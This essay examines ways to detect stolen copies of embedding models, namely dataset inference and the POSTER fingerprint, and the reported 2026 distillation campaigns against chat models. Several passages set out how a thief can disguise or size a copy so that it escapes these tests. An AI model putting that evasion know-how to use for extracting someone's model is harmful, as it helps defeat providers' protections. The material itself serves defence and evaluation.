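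Shuffling the numbers in a copy's vectors, padding the vectors with zeros or applying a linear transformation to them didn't hide the theft, and the p-values stayed below 0.01. This makes sense because the tester fits the density model to the suspect's own vectors and never compares them with the owner's.

Weak copies are harder to catch. With ImageNet pictures as queries, a copy of the ImageNet encoder made from 30,000 queries escaped detection with a p-value of 0.11, while one made from 40,000 had a p-value of 0.004. But more queries don't always make a copy easier to catch. With CIFAR-10 pictures, 10,000 queries gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ and 30,000 gave 0.09. A copy that escapes detection can still be useful. One made from 10,000 house-number pictures had a p-value of 0.079, yet it scored 87.5% on recognising clothing, compared with the target's 91.9%.

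### Comparing the shape of two spaces

If the thief hasn't disguised the copy, comparing its vectors directly with the target's may be enough to prove theft. In the same experiments, their average cosine similarity was between 0.39 and 0.95, while for independent encoders it was below 0.01. Shuffling the numbers in the copy's vectors reduced the similarity to almost zero.

A thief who sells access to a copy can apply such a disguise to every vector before sending it out. Rotating all the vectors together preserves the similarity between any two, and scaling changes only their lengths. Shifting adds the same vector to each, which preserves distances but can change cosine similarities. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, applied all three at once and lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy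 on classification tasks. But the disguised copy can no longer search databases filled with the original model's vectors.

Zhang and colleagues argue these changes defeat existing watermarks, but their analysis of EmbMarker assumes the secret vector stays fixed. If the suspect service embeds the secret text, as Peng and colleagues proposed, a rotation turns both vectors and leaves their similarity unchanged. A large shift could still break the test.

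The fingerprint that Zhang and colleagues propose, POSTER, tries to undo the disguise. The owner sends 5,000 inputs to the suspect and to its own model, then looks for the scale α, rotation R and shift d that bring the suspect's vectors p closest to the owner's vectors q. The remaining distance is

s = average of ‖α·R·p + d − q‖²

The tester gets the scale from the radius of the sphere on which the suspect's vectors lie, and the rotation and shift from standard matrix calculations. These adjustments don't change which vectors are nearer to which. If the owner's model places "fox" nearer to "cat" than to "truck" and the suspect does the reverse, no rotation, scaling or shift can make the two sets of vectors match.

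For copies of an OpenAI text model, s came to between 0.02 and 0.04, with or without the disguise. For copies of two face encoders it was between 0.25 and 0.29. To decide whether such a value is small, POSTER also measures the distance from the aligned suspect to three comparison models and computes

t = (μ − s) / (σ / √3)

where μ is the average of those three distances and σ their spread. Every copy passed the threshold of p ≤ 0.001 with 5,000 inputs. The text copies needed more than 1,000.

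The test might also flag an innocent model as stolen. Zhang and colleagues report no test with an innocent suspect, and all three comparison models were variants of the owner's model. The alignment also moves the suspect's vectors as close as possible to the owner's but doesn't do the same for the comparison models, which favours a finding of theft. And a tiny p-value doesn't require a close match. If the comparison distances were 0.308, 0.310 and 0.312, a suspect at 0.25 would get a p-value of about 0.0004, simply because those three distances are so close together. Running the test on a few dozen unrelated encoders would show how serious these problems are.

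### Invented queries and shared data

Neither test has results for a copy made with a generator. Such a copy could be harder or easier to catch with dataset inference. Of the CIFAR-10 encoder's copies, the hardest to catch was made from pictures of house numbers, which look least like the encoder's training pictures, and a generator's textures look even less like them. But data-free attacks use millions of queries instead of the 50,000 used there, and more queries generally made the copies easier to catch.

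The fingerprint depends on how well the copy matches the target on inputs that the owner chooses. A copy trained on nonsense might match poorly on real text and escape detection, but it would also be worth less to buyers. The thief's choice of loss function also affects the match. In the earlier study by Dziedzic and colleagues, copies trained with InfoNCE were at a distance of 40 to 44 from a CIFAR-10 encoder. An encoder trained independently, with the same design and training data but a different random start, was at a distance of only 34. InfoNCE ignores vector length, which may explain the large distances, and POSTER's scaling step might correct for that.

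Shared training data is a bigger problem for dataset inference. The test detects models derived from the owner's data, whether their makers copied the owner's encoder or trained on the data themselves. It could therefore flag an honest rival that used the same public web pages. The experiments don't measure this risk, because all the independent encoders in the table had trained on other datasets. To avoid it, an owner would have to base the test on data that no rival could have obtained, which a provider that trained only on public text wouldn't have.

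The unseen examples also have to come from the same source as the training examples. For SVHN, Dziedzic and colleagues merged the official training and test pictures and split them again at random, because the two sets differed too much. A text provider that compared its 2024 training documents with documents from 2026 might find a gap between the two sets in any encoder, stolen or not, because the subjects had changed. The provider should instead set aside a random sample of its documents before training begins.

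Shared data might make two encoders arrange texts more similarly even if neither was copied from the other. Jha and colleagues could translate between encoders from different developers, which suggests that such encoders already have much in common. Nobody seems to have measured how often fingerprinting with POSTER would wrongly flag an encoder as stolen because of this similarity.

### Who has to be convinced

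Dziedzic and colleagues leave the decision to a neutral arbitrator, such as law enforcement, with full access to the owner's private training data and to all the encoders. This spares the owner from showing its data to a competitor, but someone would have to compel the suspect to cooperate. The calculation needs only output vectors, so access through the suspect's API might be enough. But the ImageNet version used 200,000 training pictures, and a thief might notice so many queries. POSTER needs no training data and only 5,000 inputs.

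A threshold of 0.05 is far too loose for a search across the market. Suppose a provider tests 200 rival encoders, one of which is a copy. The test would flag about 10 of the 199 that are not copies, even if it always catches the one that is. At 0.001, the expected number of false alarms drops to about 0.2, but only if the p-values are accurate for encoders that are not copies, and shared data could make them misleading.

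A provider can close an account on suspicion, but a court would probably want to know how the test behaves on many encoders that competitors built independently. It might also ask whether the owner chose the inputs before seeing any results. The published evidence covers six independent image encoders for dataset inference and none for POSTER. This limited testing is part of a wider pattern. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language-model services, found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks.

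Account records could make a statistical match much stronger evidence, for example by showing that the suspect model's developers bought several million embeddings shortly before launching it. A watermark could add a third kind of evidence, and Diao and colleagues see attribution and legal recourse as its main uses.

### What a contract can do

A provider can act under its terms of service without proving how the copy works inside. OpenAI's terms have let customers train embedding models on its outputs as long as they don't distribute or sell those models, so selling a copy is a clearer breach than training one for internal use. The provider can also test a copy that is on sale, because anyone can buy its vectors.

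A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so it is weaker against someone who gets the vectors from another customer or downloads a published collection. Chat providers face a similar problem. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying other people's conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks.

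### The copying campaigns of 2026

The large cases that companies have made public involve chat models, and the evidence comes mostly from account records. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese labs had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in breach of its terms: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the labs through internet addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

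In response, Anthropic introduced detectors for coordinated accounts, tightened checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that the labs had exploited, and warned other companies and the authorities. It is also developing ways to make outputs less useful for copying. Just Security reports that banning accounts had limited effect because others replaced them within hours.

In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September, it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. OpenAI has reported similar activity that it attributed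 to DeepSeek, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*.

The US government backed these accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names six companies and lists Claude, Grok, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini among the targets. It recommends that US companies watch for unusual use, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share what they find. These measures are technical, and the advisory gives providers no new right to sue.

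Outsiders can check little of the evidence. The advisory says DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The three labs that Anthropic accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models.

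### What carries over to embeddings

The advisory lists chat, coding and image models but no embedding models. The campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which embedding APIs don't offer. Anthropic's main security argument is that copies may lack the safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. That argument is also weak for a model that returns only vectors.

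Tracing accounts through payments and internet addresses should work just as well for embeddings, because it doesn't depend on what the customer sends. Detecting copying from the queries would be harder. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one skill, but Tamber and colleagues copied two text encoders using ordinary web passages. The advisory suggests watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, but an honest customer with a large archive may embed all of it on the first day. If that customer were wrongly suspected of copying, altering the embeddings it received would ruin its search index.

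An embedding thief also needs less time. At the peak rate that Anthropic reported for Alibaba, sending the 8.7 million texts used by Tamber and colleagues would take about three days. A provider that reviews accounts once a week could miss the thief's account until after the thief had collected all the embeddings.
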